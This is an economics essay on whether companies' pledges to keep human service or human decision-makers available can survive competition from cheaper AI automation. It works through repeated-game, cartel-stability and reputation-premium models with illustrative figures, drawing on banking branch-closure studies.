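# Can Companies' Promises to Keep Humans Available Survive Competition on Cost?

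## What companies promise and why competition threatens it

A human-access pledge is a company's voluntary public promise that customers can reach a person, or that a person will make a given decision. Banks make such promises about branches, insurers and phone companies about helplines, and lenders and employers about who judges applications. The promise costs little while every firm in an industry employs people for this work. Once software can do the work for less, a firm that keeps its promise has to pay for staff its rivals no longer employ, and it may drop the promise as a result.

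A company can promise that customers will be able to reach a person at a branch, by phone or by online chat, and customers can test that promise by walking in or calling. They can rarely see whether a company keeps a promise that a person will make the decisions. If a bank says that a loan officer decides every refused application, the applicant gets the same letter whether the officer spent an hour on the file or clicked to accept the software's recommendation. A company can also keep one promise without the other, for instance by staffing its phones well with people who have no power to change the software's decisions.

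The most obvious reason to make a pledge is to win customers. AnswerConnect's *We Pledge People, Not Bots* commits that company, which sells telephone answering, to always using real people in its customer service. The same page cites a poll in which 69% of respondents said they would be more loyal to a company with human agents. The poll is marketing, but it shows that the company hopes to earn loyalty with its pledge. Other pledges are aimed mainly at regulators or staff. A bank that promises to keep its branches may hope to head off a law, and an employer may want to calm workers who fear layoffs. In Britain, Richard Lloyd, who chaired the inquiry behind the Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services* (October 2026), recommended that the government legislate, but he also hoped in the foreword that banks would act without waiting for legislation. Some founders and boards make pledges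 because they believe that people ought to deal with people. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a pledge comes from conviction or salesmanship until keeping it starts to cost the company money.

### The cost gap

The cost gap is the extra amount per customer that a firm spends to keep people where its rivals use machines. Suppose, using invented figures, that each customer of an insurer asks three questions a year, and that answering a question costs $7 with an employee and $1 with software. An insurer with people on every call then spends $18 a year more per customer than a fully automated rival. If its customers choose to take two of their three questions to the software, the gap shrinks to $6. A bank, by contrast, saves almost nothing when branch visits fall, because rent, security and a minimum of staff cost about the same whether two hundred people come in or twenty. Each remaining visit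 therefore costs the bank more.

The cost gap between human agents and AI may not keep growing. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices and companies to give AI harder cases that need more computing. But the comparison is with offshore agents, so a firm that had promised human agents based in its home country would probably still pay more than its automated rivals.

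Better software may even make a promise that a person will decide more expensive to keep. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), a theoretical paper on automation, cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive to reward as AI grows more reliable. A reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to keep looking, so the company must pay or supervise more to ensure that the reviewer actually checks.

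The gap affects a firm most directly through prices, because a rival with lower costs can charge less, or pay savers more interest, and draw away customers who care about price. Investors can apply pressure before any customers leave, since shareholders who see a competitor's payroll shrink will ask why this company's has not. Inside the company, the pressure comes from executives. When Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 heads of customer service in October 2025, 91% reported pressure from executives to implement AI. That figure covers only pressure from executives, so it doesn't show whether they were responding to investors, rivals or fashion. Pressure to adopt AI also doesn't always mean pressure to remove people. In a later release, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of service leaders had carried out or planned frontline layoffs because of AI through early 2027, while 85% were giving their human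 agents more responsibilities.

### Falling demand is not competition

Customers also leave human channels by choice. The Independent Review records that most banking transactions in Britain now run through mobile phones and that around 15,000 branches have closed since the 1980s. Some customers start outside the company's channels altogether. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in early 2026 and found that people with a service problem were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot.

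This drift is falling demand, which differs from competitive pressure. Even a country's only bank will close branches if its customers switch to banking on their phones and stop visiting. Competition can force a bank to close a branch that people still use, because too many other customers have moved their savings to a cheaper bank with no branches. If a company drops a promise because hardly anyone used the service, that tells us little about whether rivals can force a company to break its word.

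Histories of branch closures mix two causes, competition and customer demand, sometimes within a few lines. City AM's *UK banks carry out sweeping branch closures as customers go digital* describes traditional banks as scrambling to keep pace with digital challengers such as Monzo and Revolut, then quotes a director of UK Finance, the banks' trade body, on a shift "driven by customer demand". Both may well be true. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025) studied American branches from 2001 to 2023 and found more openings and more closings in areas where households had taken up digital banking and moved quickly to get better interest rates. Banks kept branches where depositors cared less about rates, because they could pay those depositors low interest and keep the difference. Both causes therefore involve the same customers, since a household that banks by phone no longer needs the counter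 and can also compare rates in a minute.

Jiang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Bank competition amid digital disruption*, come closer to separating the causes by using the staggered arrival of 3G mobile networks across the United States. As 3G spread, tech-savvy households took up mobile banking and banks cut their branch networks, especially in counties with younger populations. On this account, customers' habits changed first, and competition shaped how each bank responded.

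Evidence from Central, Eastern and Southeastern Europe fits that explanation less well. Beckmann and Weinel, in *The changing geography of banking in CESEE*, mapped bank branches in ten countries in 2013 and 2021 and found that the number had fallen by more than 30%. Closures were strongly linked with mergers but not with digital access. Mergers are a separate explanation from falling demand or undercutting, since a bank that buys its neighbour may end up with two branches on one street. The likelihood of a branch closing fell as the number of competing branches nearby rose to nine, then increased beyond that. Beckmann and Weinel call their analysis exploratory and claim no causal effects, so it is more a reason to doubt the simple digital explanation than a basis for replacing it.

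Usage figures can also mislead, because a company can cause the fall in demand that it later cites. If it closes half its branches or makes its telephone number hard to find, fewer people will use what remains. The Independent Review reports estimates that around 40% of consumers had been unable to reach a local in-person service after cutbacks, and that nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed. More than three million British adults still regularly rely on such services. Customers may also want a service to exist even if they rarely use it. In Gartner's customer survey, half of respondents found service easier when companies use generative AI, yet 87% called the option of reaching a human essential.

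### What can become of a pledge

A pledge can end up in one of four ways.

| Outcome | What the company does | Example: a helpline | Example: a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Delivers what it promised, to everyone the promise covers | People answer as before | A person weighs each case |
| Narrowed | Openly cuts the promise down to fewer customers, hours or matters | People answer for premium customers only | A person decides only the large claims |
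| Kept in name only | Leaves the wording alone while the substance shrinks | The number still works, after a fifty-minute wait | An employee approves the software's verdicts at a few seconds each |
| Dropped | Withdraws the promise or stops honouring it | The line closes | The software decides alone |

The third row, nominal compliance, means keeping the wording of a promise while the service or judgement behind it shrinks. A company that narrows a pledge tells customers what they have lost, but under nominal compliance they have to find out for themselves. Nominal compliance can be hard to identify, because a helpline's waiting time may double in a bad winter without anyone having planned it.

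Nobody can foresee the costs of an open-ended pledge, such as a promise to answer the phone "forever". If those costs rise too far, the company must either withdraw the pledge publicly or keep it in name while letting the service decline. A dated pledge sounds weaker, but it gives the company a way out on a stated date, when it must renew or drop the pledge and everyone can review its record. A company that honours a dated pledge until it expires has kept it, even if it does not renew it.

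Wording matters as much, because a company can hardly break a promise as vague as "put people first", while a missed promise to answer calls within five minutes is visible. Even a precise promise protects little if outsiders cannot check it, and promises about decisions are harder to check than promises about access. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat a firm's degree of automation as an internal choice that competitors cannot observe or verify either.

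A promise is easier to believe when breaking it is expensive. A company can delete a sentence from its website for free, but getting out of a long lease or a union agreement costs a good deal. Bringing back human service after automating it is also expensive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe automation as substantially irreversible, with large costs that a firm cannot recover, and a company that has dismissed its trained staff will struggle to restore the old service by the next quarter.

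### Why holding back may not pay

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has names for this difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which two people, Bill and Rose, each own a cap in the colour the other likes better. His is blue and hers is red. Each would most like to have both caps, and each must decide whether to give their own cap to the other or keep it.

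Suppose Bill and Rose each value their own cap at 1 point and the other's at 2. If both hand over their caps, each finishes with 2 points. If both keep them, each has 1. If Bill keeps his and Rose hands hers over, Bill has 3 and Rose has 0. So Bill does better by keeping his cap whether Rose hands hers over (3 points against 2) or keeps it (1 against 0). Keeping the cap is a dominant strategy, a choice that gives the best result whatever the others do. The same is true for Rose, so they end with 1 point each when they could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting, though all would be better off if none did.

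Now suppose Bill and Rose promise each other beforehand to swap. If nobody can punish cheating, the promise changes nothing unless it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it out of self-interest. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes how a party weighs the gain from cheating against the future benefits it will lose once the other finds out and stops dealing. If Bill and Rose meet only once, each does better by cheating. If they bring new caps every Saturday, with no last Saturday in sight, Bill gains one point by cheating today but loses one on every Saturday after that, so the promise can hold.

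The worry about pledges is that two competing insurers could be in the same position as Bill and Rose. If each insurer makes more money by automating its helpline, whatever the other does, neither will hold back for long. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive a similar result for automation in general, using a formal model in which the harm comes from laid-off workers spending less.

The comparison does not fit every industry, though. Insurers face a prisoner's dilemma only if they all end up worse off when they all automate. If customers barely miss the helpline and premiums fall, the firms have abandoned a promise but are not in a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge of human access is also normally made to customers, who can end the relationship, as the wronged party does in Telser's account, if they notice the breach and have somewhere better to go.

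### Restraint or product feature

One hypothesis is that a pledge is a form of restraint that rivals will undercut. A firm automates and lowers its prices, the most exposed of the pledging firms follows, and those still holding out face more cheap competitors than before. This step-by-step collapse of restraint is called unraveling. If the hypothesis is right, firms should abandon their pledges one after another as the cost gap opens, and the surviving pledges should be mostly in markets with little competition.

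Under the rival hypothesis, human contact is a product feature that some customers will pay for. A firm that supplies it earns a quality premium, which is the extra profit it makes because customers trust it to provide something better. It loses that premium if it cheats them. The market should then split into cheap automated firms and more expensive staffed ones, with pledges lasting among the firms that charge more.

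American banking has some of each. Jiang and colleagues found that banks less reliant on branches closed them and competed on price, while banks more reliant on branches kept them and raised their spreads, the margin between what a bank earns on money and what it pays savers. This looks partly like customers paying for a feature, but older savers ended up worse off, and an earlier draft of the paper describes the remaining branch banks as gaining market power over customers who depend on branches. Paying more for lack of an alternative is different from paying more for a service one likes, though either will keep a branch open. Surveys of what customers call essential do not help much here, because respondents do not have to pay for what they choose.

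People also ask whether AI companies' safety promises can survive competition. Several of these companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies on what they will do when their models reach dangerous capabilities, but they compete with rivals that may not hold back. Companies have been making and breaking promises about human service for much longer, so that record may help predict whether the safety commitments will last. However, the people a safety commitment protects may not notice when it is broken, whereas a caller notices at once when no one picks up.

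## Game theory: when restraint among rivals breaks down

Suppose ten insurers all run staffed helplines, and each earns more this way than it would if all ten automated and cut their prices. Any one of them could earn still more by automating alone, until the others did the same. The promise to keep staff can hold if the later losses outweigh the immediate gain. Game theorists have worked out how heavily a firm must weigh those losses for this to happen.

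### How patient the firms have to be

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice again and again. Suppose each firm cooperates until somebody defects, after which all of them defect for good. Game theorists call this a grim strategy. A firm then does best to keep its promise as long as

δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN)

Here πC is the firm's profit per period while everyone cooperates. If it defects, it earns πD for one period, before the others react, and πN per period after cooperation collapses. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. For a firm that wants a 10% yearly return, a dollar next year is worth about 91 cents now, so δ is about 0.91 when a period is one year.

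The formula above comes from comparing the profits from cooperating and defecting. A firm that always cooperates earns πC every period, which is worth πC/(1 − δ) today. A firm that defects earns πD once and πN in every later period, which is worth πD + δπN/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, and rearranging that inequality gives the formula.

Under simple price competition, where all customers go to the cheapest seller, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation depends only on the number of firms. Suppose the ten insurers together earn $100 million a year, or $10 million each. A defector that undercuts the others by a few cents takes the whole $100 million for a year, and then the rivals undercut one another until nobody earns anything. The condition becomes δ ≥ (100 − 10)/100, or 0.9. For N firms it is δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, so two firms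 need a discount factor of only 0.5. The threshold rises with the number of firms because each firm's share from cooperating shrinks, while a defector can still take the whole market.

That calculation leaves out what the defector saves on staff. If automation adds another $50 million to the defector's first-year profit, sustaining restraint requires a discount factor of 0.67 with two firms and 0.93 with ten. So a wider cost gap makes restraint harder to sustain even when the number of firms stays the same.

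Restraint also depends on the length of a "period", which is the time rivals take to notice a defection and respond. If they respond within a year, ten firms with a δ of 0.91 can just sustain their restraint. If they take three years, the same 10% return gives a δ of 0.75, and no more than four firms can. Anyone can find out within days that a rival's helpline has gone, but it could take years to discover that a rival's loan officers have stopped reading the files. A firm's δ also falls if it thinks the arrangement might collapse anyway. A one-in-five chance of collapse each year lowers it from 0.91 to 0.73, which is enough for three firms at most.

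Each firm has to meet the condition, so the least patient firm may cause the arrangement to fail. An insurer that is short of cash may care much more about this year's profit than its rivals do. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, found a way for firms that differ in patience to keep cooperating on prices. The less patient firms start with the largest share of the market and gradually give it up to the more patient ones. It's hard to see how companies that make separate public pledges could arrange such a transfer.

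Adding firms does not always make cooperation harder. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applied the same condition to environmental treaties, using models by the economist Scott Barrett. In one version, it found that a discount factor of 0.5 was enough however many countries took part. A country that stops cutting its pollution saves money but, unlike the insurer, doesn't win all its rivals' customers. Pledges could resemble either case, depending on how quickly customers switch to a cheaper firm.

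But punishing a defector forever, as the grim strategy requires, also hurts the punishers. FAO points out that after a defection, all the parties would therefore have an incentive to renegotiate and resume cooperating. A party that foresees this has less reason to fear the punishment. When FAO considered only punishments that the parties would not want to renegotiate, large groups could no longer always sustain full cooperation, even if they were extremely patient.

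### How one exit can lead to the next

Under the grim strategy, all firms defect together after the first breach. Unraveling is more gradual and can stop partway. In a hypothetical market, five firms have made the same pledge but tolerate different cost gaps before dropping it. Firm A tolerates a gap of $1 per customer, B $2, C $3, D $4 and E $5. The gap starts at $1.50 and grows each time a firm drops the pledge. The table shows the gap at which each firm makes its final decision.

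| Firm | Gap it tolerates | If each exit adds $0.80 | If each exit adds $0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1.50: leaves | $1.50: leaves |
| B | $2 | $2.30: leaves | $2.40: leaves |
| C | $3 | $3.10: leaves | $3.30: leaves |
| D | $4 | $3.90: stays | $4.20: leaves |
| E | $5 | $3.90: stays | $5.10: leaves |

A difference of ten cents per exit determines whether two pledges survive or none do. An observer would have trouble predicting the outcome, because the two cases still look similar after two exits, with gaps of $3.10 and $3.30.

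A single firm's tolerance can matter just as much. If A could tolerate $1.60, nobody would leave. If C could tolerate $3.50, only two firms would leave, even with the faster-growing gap. An industry's average commitment to human service is therefore little help in predicting whether its pledges will last. We'd need to know how the firms' breaking points are spaced.

The gap could grow with each exit, partly because call centres, like bank branches, have fixed costs, and a firm that loses customers to a cheaper rival must spread those costs over fewer people. Suppliers, such as the contractors who recruit and train agents, may also drop out. But an exit could also help the remaining firms if customers who want to talk to a person move to them. The gap per customer might then shrink, and the unraveling would stop.

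### A model of competitive automation

The best-known recent argument that firms cannot restrain themselves is a model that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first published in March 2026. It is based on the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces an employee with AI saves on wages, but the employee has less to spend. The lost sales fall on every firm in the sector, so the firm that made the cut bears only its share of the loss.

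In the model, N identical firms each have L tasks to do, and firm i automates a share αi of them. A task costs the wage w if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating the task saves s = w − c. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction η of the lost income, through a new job or benefits for example. Each automated task therefore reduces demand by

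ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

and firm i's profit is

πi = Π0 + L(sαi − ℓᾱ − (k/2)αi²)

where Π0 is the profit each firm makes if nobody automates, ᾱ is the average automation rate across all the firms, and k reflects how quickly tasks become harder to hand over to AI.

When firm i automates one more task, it gains s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost demand. It keeps automating until the growing difficulty offsets the net gain, at an automation rate of (s − ℓ/N)/k. If all the firms jointly chose one rate to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. A coalition of M firms counts M shares of the loss, so its members stop at (s − Mℓ/N)/k.

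This example sets the wage at 1 and takes the other values from one of the paper's illustrations: c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, k = 1 and N = 7. Automating a task then saves 0.7 and reduces demand by 0.35, of which each firm bears 0.05. With these values, the profit formula gives the following profits per task, relative to a sector with no automation.

| Situation | Share of tasks automated | Profit per task |
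|---|---|---|
| All seven firms act alone | 0.65 | 0.016 |
| All seven choose jointly | 0.35 | 0.061 |
| Coalition of five: each member | 0.45 | 0.036 |
| Coalition of five: each outsider | 0.65 | 0.066 |
| One firm breaks a joint agreement of seven | 0.65 | 0.106 |

The firms earn almost four times as much extra profit from automation when they agree on a lower rate. But a firm earns even more if it breaks the agreement while the other six keep it. If only five firms form a coalition, the two outside it earn nearly twice as much as its members, because they benefit from the members' restraint without restraining themselves.

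An outsider automates 65% of its tasks in every row because its formula doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Automating at that rate is therefore a dominant strategy, and all seven firms would do it at once. Explaining why pledges unravel one after another requires a further mechanism, such as the growing cost gap in the five-firm example.

If every task is equally easy to automate (k = 0), the model can become a simple prisoner's dilemma. If AI costs 0.7 per task, automating saves only 0.3, while the lost demand stays at 0.35. When all seven firms automate everything, each is 0.05 per task worse off than if they had all kept their people. A firm that automates alone gains 0.25, and a firm that is the only one to keep its people loses 0.30.

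Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on automation would solve the problem if it charged each firm for the demand it takes from its rivals. In the seven-firm example, that tax would be 0.30 per task. A universal basic income would not change the automation rate, because it raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates.

They also give four reasons why an agreement among the firms to hold back on automation would fail. First, a firm gains by breaking the agreement even if all the others keep it. Second, the harm from each firm's automation is spread thinly across many rivals, so no two firms have enough at stake to negotiate. Third, firms cannot verify how much of a rival's work is automated. Fourth, automation is costly to reverse, so punishing a defector does not undo what it did, while a firm that waits loses market share. They add that having many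 firms makes defection harder to detect and punishment harder to sustain.

### How far the argument applies to pledges

Rivals' compliance is hard to observe mainly when the promise is about who makes decisions, since anyone can ring a helpline to check whether a person answers. The gain from breaking an agreement and the cost of reversing automation both depend on how firms behave over time, and the formal model has only one period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue informally that repeated play would not rescue an agreement, but their own profit formula is less discouraging. Putting the profits from the table into the repeated-game condition gives a minimum discount factor of (0.106 − 0.061)/(0.106 − 0.016) = 0.5. An agreement can therefore hold if firms value next period's profit at least half as much as this period's, as most companies do from one year to the next. This threshold does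 not depend on the number of firms, as long as they would automate some but not all of their tasks whether they act separately or together.

Irreversibility also matters less than it seems. The grim strategy already assumes that the defector stays automated forever, and the threat still works because the others automate too. Irreversibility may even make the threat more believable. FAO's worry was that punishers would soon want to go back to cooperating, but firms that have dismissed their trained staff cannot easily do so. Detection remains a problem, because if a breach stays hidden for years, the defector enjoys its advantage for longer and δ falls.

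Cheap AI also weakens the case for total restraint. Keeping people on every task is best for the firms jointly only while s is below ℓ, which, with the wage and spending figures above, means AI must cost more than 65% of what a person costs. Once it gets cheaper, even seven firms in perfect agreement would automate some of the work. The patience needed for full restraint rises well before that point. In the version where every task is equally easy to automate, seven firms need a δ of 0.5 when automating saves 0.2 per task, and 0.83 when it saves 0.3. When the saving reaches 0.35, they gain nothing from holding back together. The model may therefore support an agreement to automate more slowly, but in it, firms with very cheap AI have no shared financial reason to promise that a person will handle everything.

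The size of the shared loss is also doubtful, at least for a single industry. A λ of 0.5 means that workers spend half their income on the sector's products, and hardly anyone spends that much on insurance. If λ is 0.05, firms acting alone automate 69.5% of their tasks and firms acting jointly automate 66.5%, so cooperation barely matters. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas anticipate this objection, arguing that looking at one sector understates the problem because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. That's a fair point about the whole economy, but it gives a handful of insurers little reason to protect their helplines, since nearly all the spending they would preserve would go to other industries.

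The most important assumption for human-access pledges is that a person's work is never worth more to the customer than a machine's. But a firm makes such a pledge largely because it thinks some customers will pay for human service. In the basic model, each task produces the same output whether a person or a machine does it, and all firms sell at one price. An extension lets AI produce more than a person, which makes the race worse because each firm then also hopes to take market share from the others.

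*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) changes that assumption and comes closest among published models to a direct challenge. In its model, a firm that keeps a human team working with AI earns more from each additional customer than an automated firm does, but it has to meet a regular payroll, so whether the team pays for itself depends on the number of customers. If most firms keep their teams, local workers have money to spend and the teams are worth their cost. If most firms automate, the market shrinks until firms can no longer afford a team. Both situations can be stable, and automation is no longer a dominant strategy. Banerjee and Wang treat the earlier result as a special case in which wages affect demand too weakly to change what each firm prefers.

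This model does produce a cascade. Its central illustration uses figures based on American professional services. If automation replaces less than about 36% of a team, firms keep their people, and if it replaces more than about 39%, they automate. In between, either outcome can last. At 37.5%, the tipping point comes when about 52% of firms still have full human teams. Below that share, firms that look only at current profits automate one after another, and above it they rebuild their teams. Firms that look ahead may also automate simply because they expect others to.

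In such a market, a believable pledge could help by changing what rivals expect, which it could not do in a prisoner's dilemma, where each firm would automate even if it were certain that the others would not. But the range in which both outcomes are possible is only about three percentage points wide in the central case, and roughly one point when wages respond more strongly to falling employment. Banerjee and Wang present these numbers as an illustration, not as estimates, and they chose the extra margin from human service without measuring it.

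*The Capability Transfer* (2026), another follow-up, tests what happens when automation also erodes workers' skills. It finds that the original automation rates and tax stay the same only if all the firms are alike. When some automate more than others, the total loss is larger. Companies that make pledges differ a good deal from those that don't, so results for identical firms are an unreliable guide to them.

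Economists also disagree about whether lost wages mean lost demand. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht argues that basic economic principles rule out a similar account of AI in a widely read Citrini Research post. That criticism targets the post and not the formal model, though both share the idea that layoffs can destroy the demand firms depend on. The money workers lose goes to the owners of firms, who may spend or invest it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this could offset the lost demand in a frictionless economy. But they argue that wealthy owners buy few additional mass-market goods, and that falling interest rates cannot turn all the extra savings into investment when rates are already near zero. They also say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which their mechanism would show up clearly. Evidence for it would be profits falling across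 an industry while it sheds workers.

The left-wing critique in Unpopular Front's *marx keynes and ai* accepts the mechanism, which it compares to Marx's idea that competition forces firms into self-defeating choices, but calls for social control of investment because a tax seems too mild. It also cites economist James Crotty's argument that firms invest in technology they doubt because they fear being left behind. If that fear drives automation, a firm might drop its pledge before the cost gap is large enough to justify doing so.

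### Small groups that hold together

An agreement can survive without including everyone. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied a cartel that sets a high price while outside firms sell as much as they like at that price. The outsiders always earn more than the members, but when a member leaves, the cartel weakens and the price falls for every firm, including the one that left. If the price would fall far enough, a member earns more by staying.

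d'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. They proved that with a finite number of identical firms there is always a stable cartel, although the proof allows for a "cartel" of one. If firms are so small and numerous that no single exit affects the price, none is stable. In their worked example, the stable size is three members whenever the industry has at least four firms. Three firms out of four may have a good deal of influence over prices, but three out of four hundred have almost none.

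The same test applies to the seven-firm automation model. Each member of a coalition of five earns 0.036 per task, but a firm that leaves earns 0.046 once the other four adjust, so the coalition fails. A coalition of four also fails, because a member can raise its profit from 0.028 to 0.031 by leaving. With three members, a firm earns 0.021 whether it stays or leaves, so the coalition can just hold. Those three firms automate 55% of their tasks instead of 65%, which lowers the sector average from 65% to about 61%, a change most customers would hardly notice.

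Both calculations treat the firms' products as identical. Posada examined cartels whose members sell differentiated products and found that firms outside the cartel do not necessarily get a free ride. This could matter for pledges, because people who dislike talking to software see an automated helpline and a staffed one as different products.

Treaties between countries face a similar difficulty, since no world government can force a country to sign or comply. Barrett (1998) showed in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement, but "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as two hundred, depending on the problem. The three-firm coalitions above therefore follow from particular assumptions about costs and demand, and there is no general rule that cooperation fails beyond three firms.

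In the treaty models, however, FAO found that large groups can cooperate fully mainly when cooperation achieves little. In one simulation of payments to conserve wildlife, 71 countries could sustain full cooperation when the gain for a group of twenty was only 0.02 in the model's units, but only three could when the gain was 1,823. A large gain from cooperation usually comes with a strong incentive to let others do the work.

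FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* compares this theory with actual treaties. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which signed for Canada, agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea, which had nearly wiped the animals out. Russia and the United States, where the seals bred, gave Canada and Japan a share of their annual harvest as compensation. Officials could board and search another country's ships. If somebody broke the rules and the parties could not agree on a remedy, any one of them could end the whole treaty with nine months' notice. Each country therefore knew that cheating might bring back the unrestricted hunting that had hurt them all.

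Companies that make separate pledges have almost none of this. An insurer cannot inspect a rival's claims department or pay the rival to keep its staff, and competition authorities would probably object if insurers made such a deal. One company's broken promise also does not normally release the others from theirs, though a company could write its pledge that way.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may be less of an exception than it looks. It imposed heavy obligations on many countries and discouraged them from staying out by banning trade in those chemicals with countries that did, but FAO argues that it may have achieved little beyond what countries would have done anyway. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion if other countries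 took part, or $1,373 billion even if the United States acted alone. A company whose staffed helpline brings in more than it costs is in a similar position, and could keep its pledge after every rival had automated.

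## Economic theory of the promise as a selling point

A staffed helpline can pay for itself only if some customers choose a company, or stay with it, because a person will answer. The seven-firm automation model leaves this out, but other economic models cover markets where firms sell better and worse versions of a product. A pledge to keep humans available is more likely to survive in those models, though mainly if few rivals make the same one.

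### How a rival's automation can help

*Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) models a market in which firms decide whether to enter, then choose their product's quality, then set prices. Customers all agree on which product is better, but those with higher incomes will pay more for it. If two firms offer the same quality, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. One firm therefore chooses the highest quality it can, the other chooses a lower one, and both make a profit.

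To apply the formulas to two insurers, suppose that customers' incomes run from 1 to 3 units and that quality is 3 for the staffed insurer, 2 for its partly automated rival, and 1 for going uninsured. The staffed insurer charges 0.56 and earns revenue of 0.93, while the rival charges 0.17 and earns 0.06. If the rival then automates fully and its quality drops to 1.5, the staffed insurer can charge 0.83 and earn 1.39 without improving anything. Because the two insurers now compete less closely, the rival's revenue also rises, doubling to 0.11, and customers of both pay more.

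This is the opposite of unraveling. But the model assumes that quality costs nothing, so a real insurer would benefit only if its customers paid enough extra to cover its staff. The result also depends on there being two firms. When Shaked and Sutton let three or more into the market, all of them chose the top quality and competition drove their profits to zero. Similarly, if every insurer promises a human helpline, the promise gives customers no reason to prefer any one of them. A wider spread of incomes leaves room for more products, but Shaked and Sutton could not prove that the firms would then choose different qualities.

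Customers may also disagree about which service is better. Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, distinguished differences in quality, which everyone ranks the same way, from differences in taste, and found that competition leads to different results in the two cases. Someone who would rather type a question at midnight than phone a stranger may prefer the automated insurer even at the same price. The more such customers there are, the less the staffed insurer can rely on Shaked and Sutton's result.

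*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way, using a model of legal services. In the model, challengers that use AI win the most price-sensitive work from a premium law firm. The remaining clients care less about price, so the firm can charge them a higher markup. This holds only while the firm's own use of AI stays the same. If it adopts AI as well, its costs fall and it can compete for the price-sensitive work again, so its prices could rise or fall.

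The evidence from banking is mixed. The branch-reliant banks that Jiang and colleagues studied raised their spreads, but Koont (2023) found that digital banking lowered average markups on deposits and loans, and that customers, mostly wealthier ones, gained more from it than banks did. Both findings can be true if competition intensified for people who bank by phone and weakened for those who need a branch. The UCLA Anderson Review, summarising the work of Jiang and colleagues, reports a split like this among households with incomes below $30,000. The share with no bank account or only limited banking services fell by nearly 45% among younger households and rose by more than 31% among older ones.

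A firm can stand out in this way and still use automation. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models a company that chooses how many agents to employ and how to divide the work between them and chatbots. In its numerical example, adding chatbots to a team of three agents raised profit by 41%. Combining chatbots with one agent and low-quality service earned nearly the same profit as combining them with three agents and high-quality service. Using only people or only chatbots was less profitable. A promise that customers can always reach a person fits the high-quality option, but a promise to use only people gives up some profit.

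### What makes a firm keep its word

Once customers pay extra for human service, a firm can make more money by secretly giving them something cheaper. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm would resist that temptation if no court enforced its promises and its managers did not value honesty for its own sake. They assumed that customers tell one another about any cheating, so a firm that cheats loses all future sales of the better product. Losing those sales does not deter a firm whose price only just covers the cost of good service, because they would have earned it no profit. Customers therefore have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money", so that the firm has future profits to lose by cheating.

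Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium must be. Let p be the price, c the cost of the promised service, c₀ the cost of the worst service the firm could get away with, and r the interest rate per period. A firm that cheats saves c − c₀ once. It then loses the premium, p − c, in every later period, and that stream of income is worth (p − c)/r today. The firm keeps its word as long as

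(p − c)/r ≥ c − c₀

or, as the working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980) puts it, p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

Suppose serving a customer costs £20 a year with people and £8 with software. At an interest rate of 10%, the premium must be at least 10% of the £12 difference, or £1.20. The table shows how this minimum grows when each condition changes on its own.

| Condition | Smallest premium that keeps the firm honest |
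|---|---|
| Customers discover cheating after a year, and r is 10% | £1.20 |
| The firm is short of cash and discounts at 25% | £3.00 |
| Customers take three years to discover cheating | £3.97 |
| The firm has a one-in-five chance of closing each year | £4.50 |
| Cheating has only a one-in-five chance of discovery each year | £6.00 |

The last row matters most for promises that a person will make a decision. Infrequent purchases also raise the required premium. If customers come back only once in ten years, a 10% yearly rate becomes 159% per purchase, and the premium must exceed the entire saving from cheating. Klein and Leffler point out that selling several products helps, because a customer whose bank lets them down over a loan may also close their savings account.

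A known end date weakens a firm's reason to keep its promise more than a high interest rate does. If everyone knows that a firm will close in December, it has no future sales to protect in its last months. Customers who expect it to cheat then will not pay a premium, so the firm has nothing to protect in the months before that either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Klein and Leffler found that a premium can still deter cheating when the firm will close someday but nobody knows when. An owner who plans to sell the company next year is in a similar position to one who plans to close it, unless the buyer will pay for customers' trust. Buyers can see last year's profit in the accounts much more easily than they can see how many customers are about to give up on the helpline.

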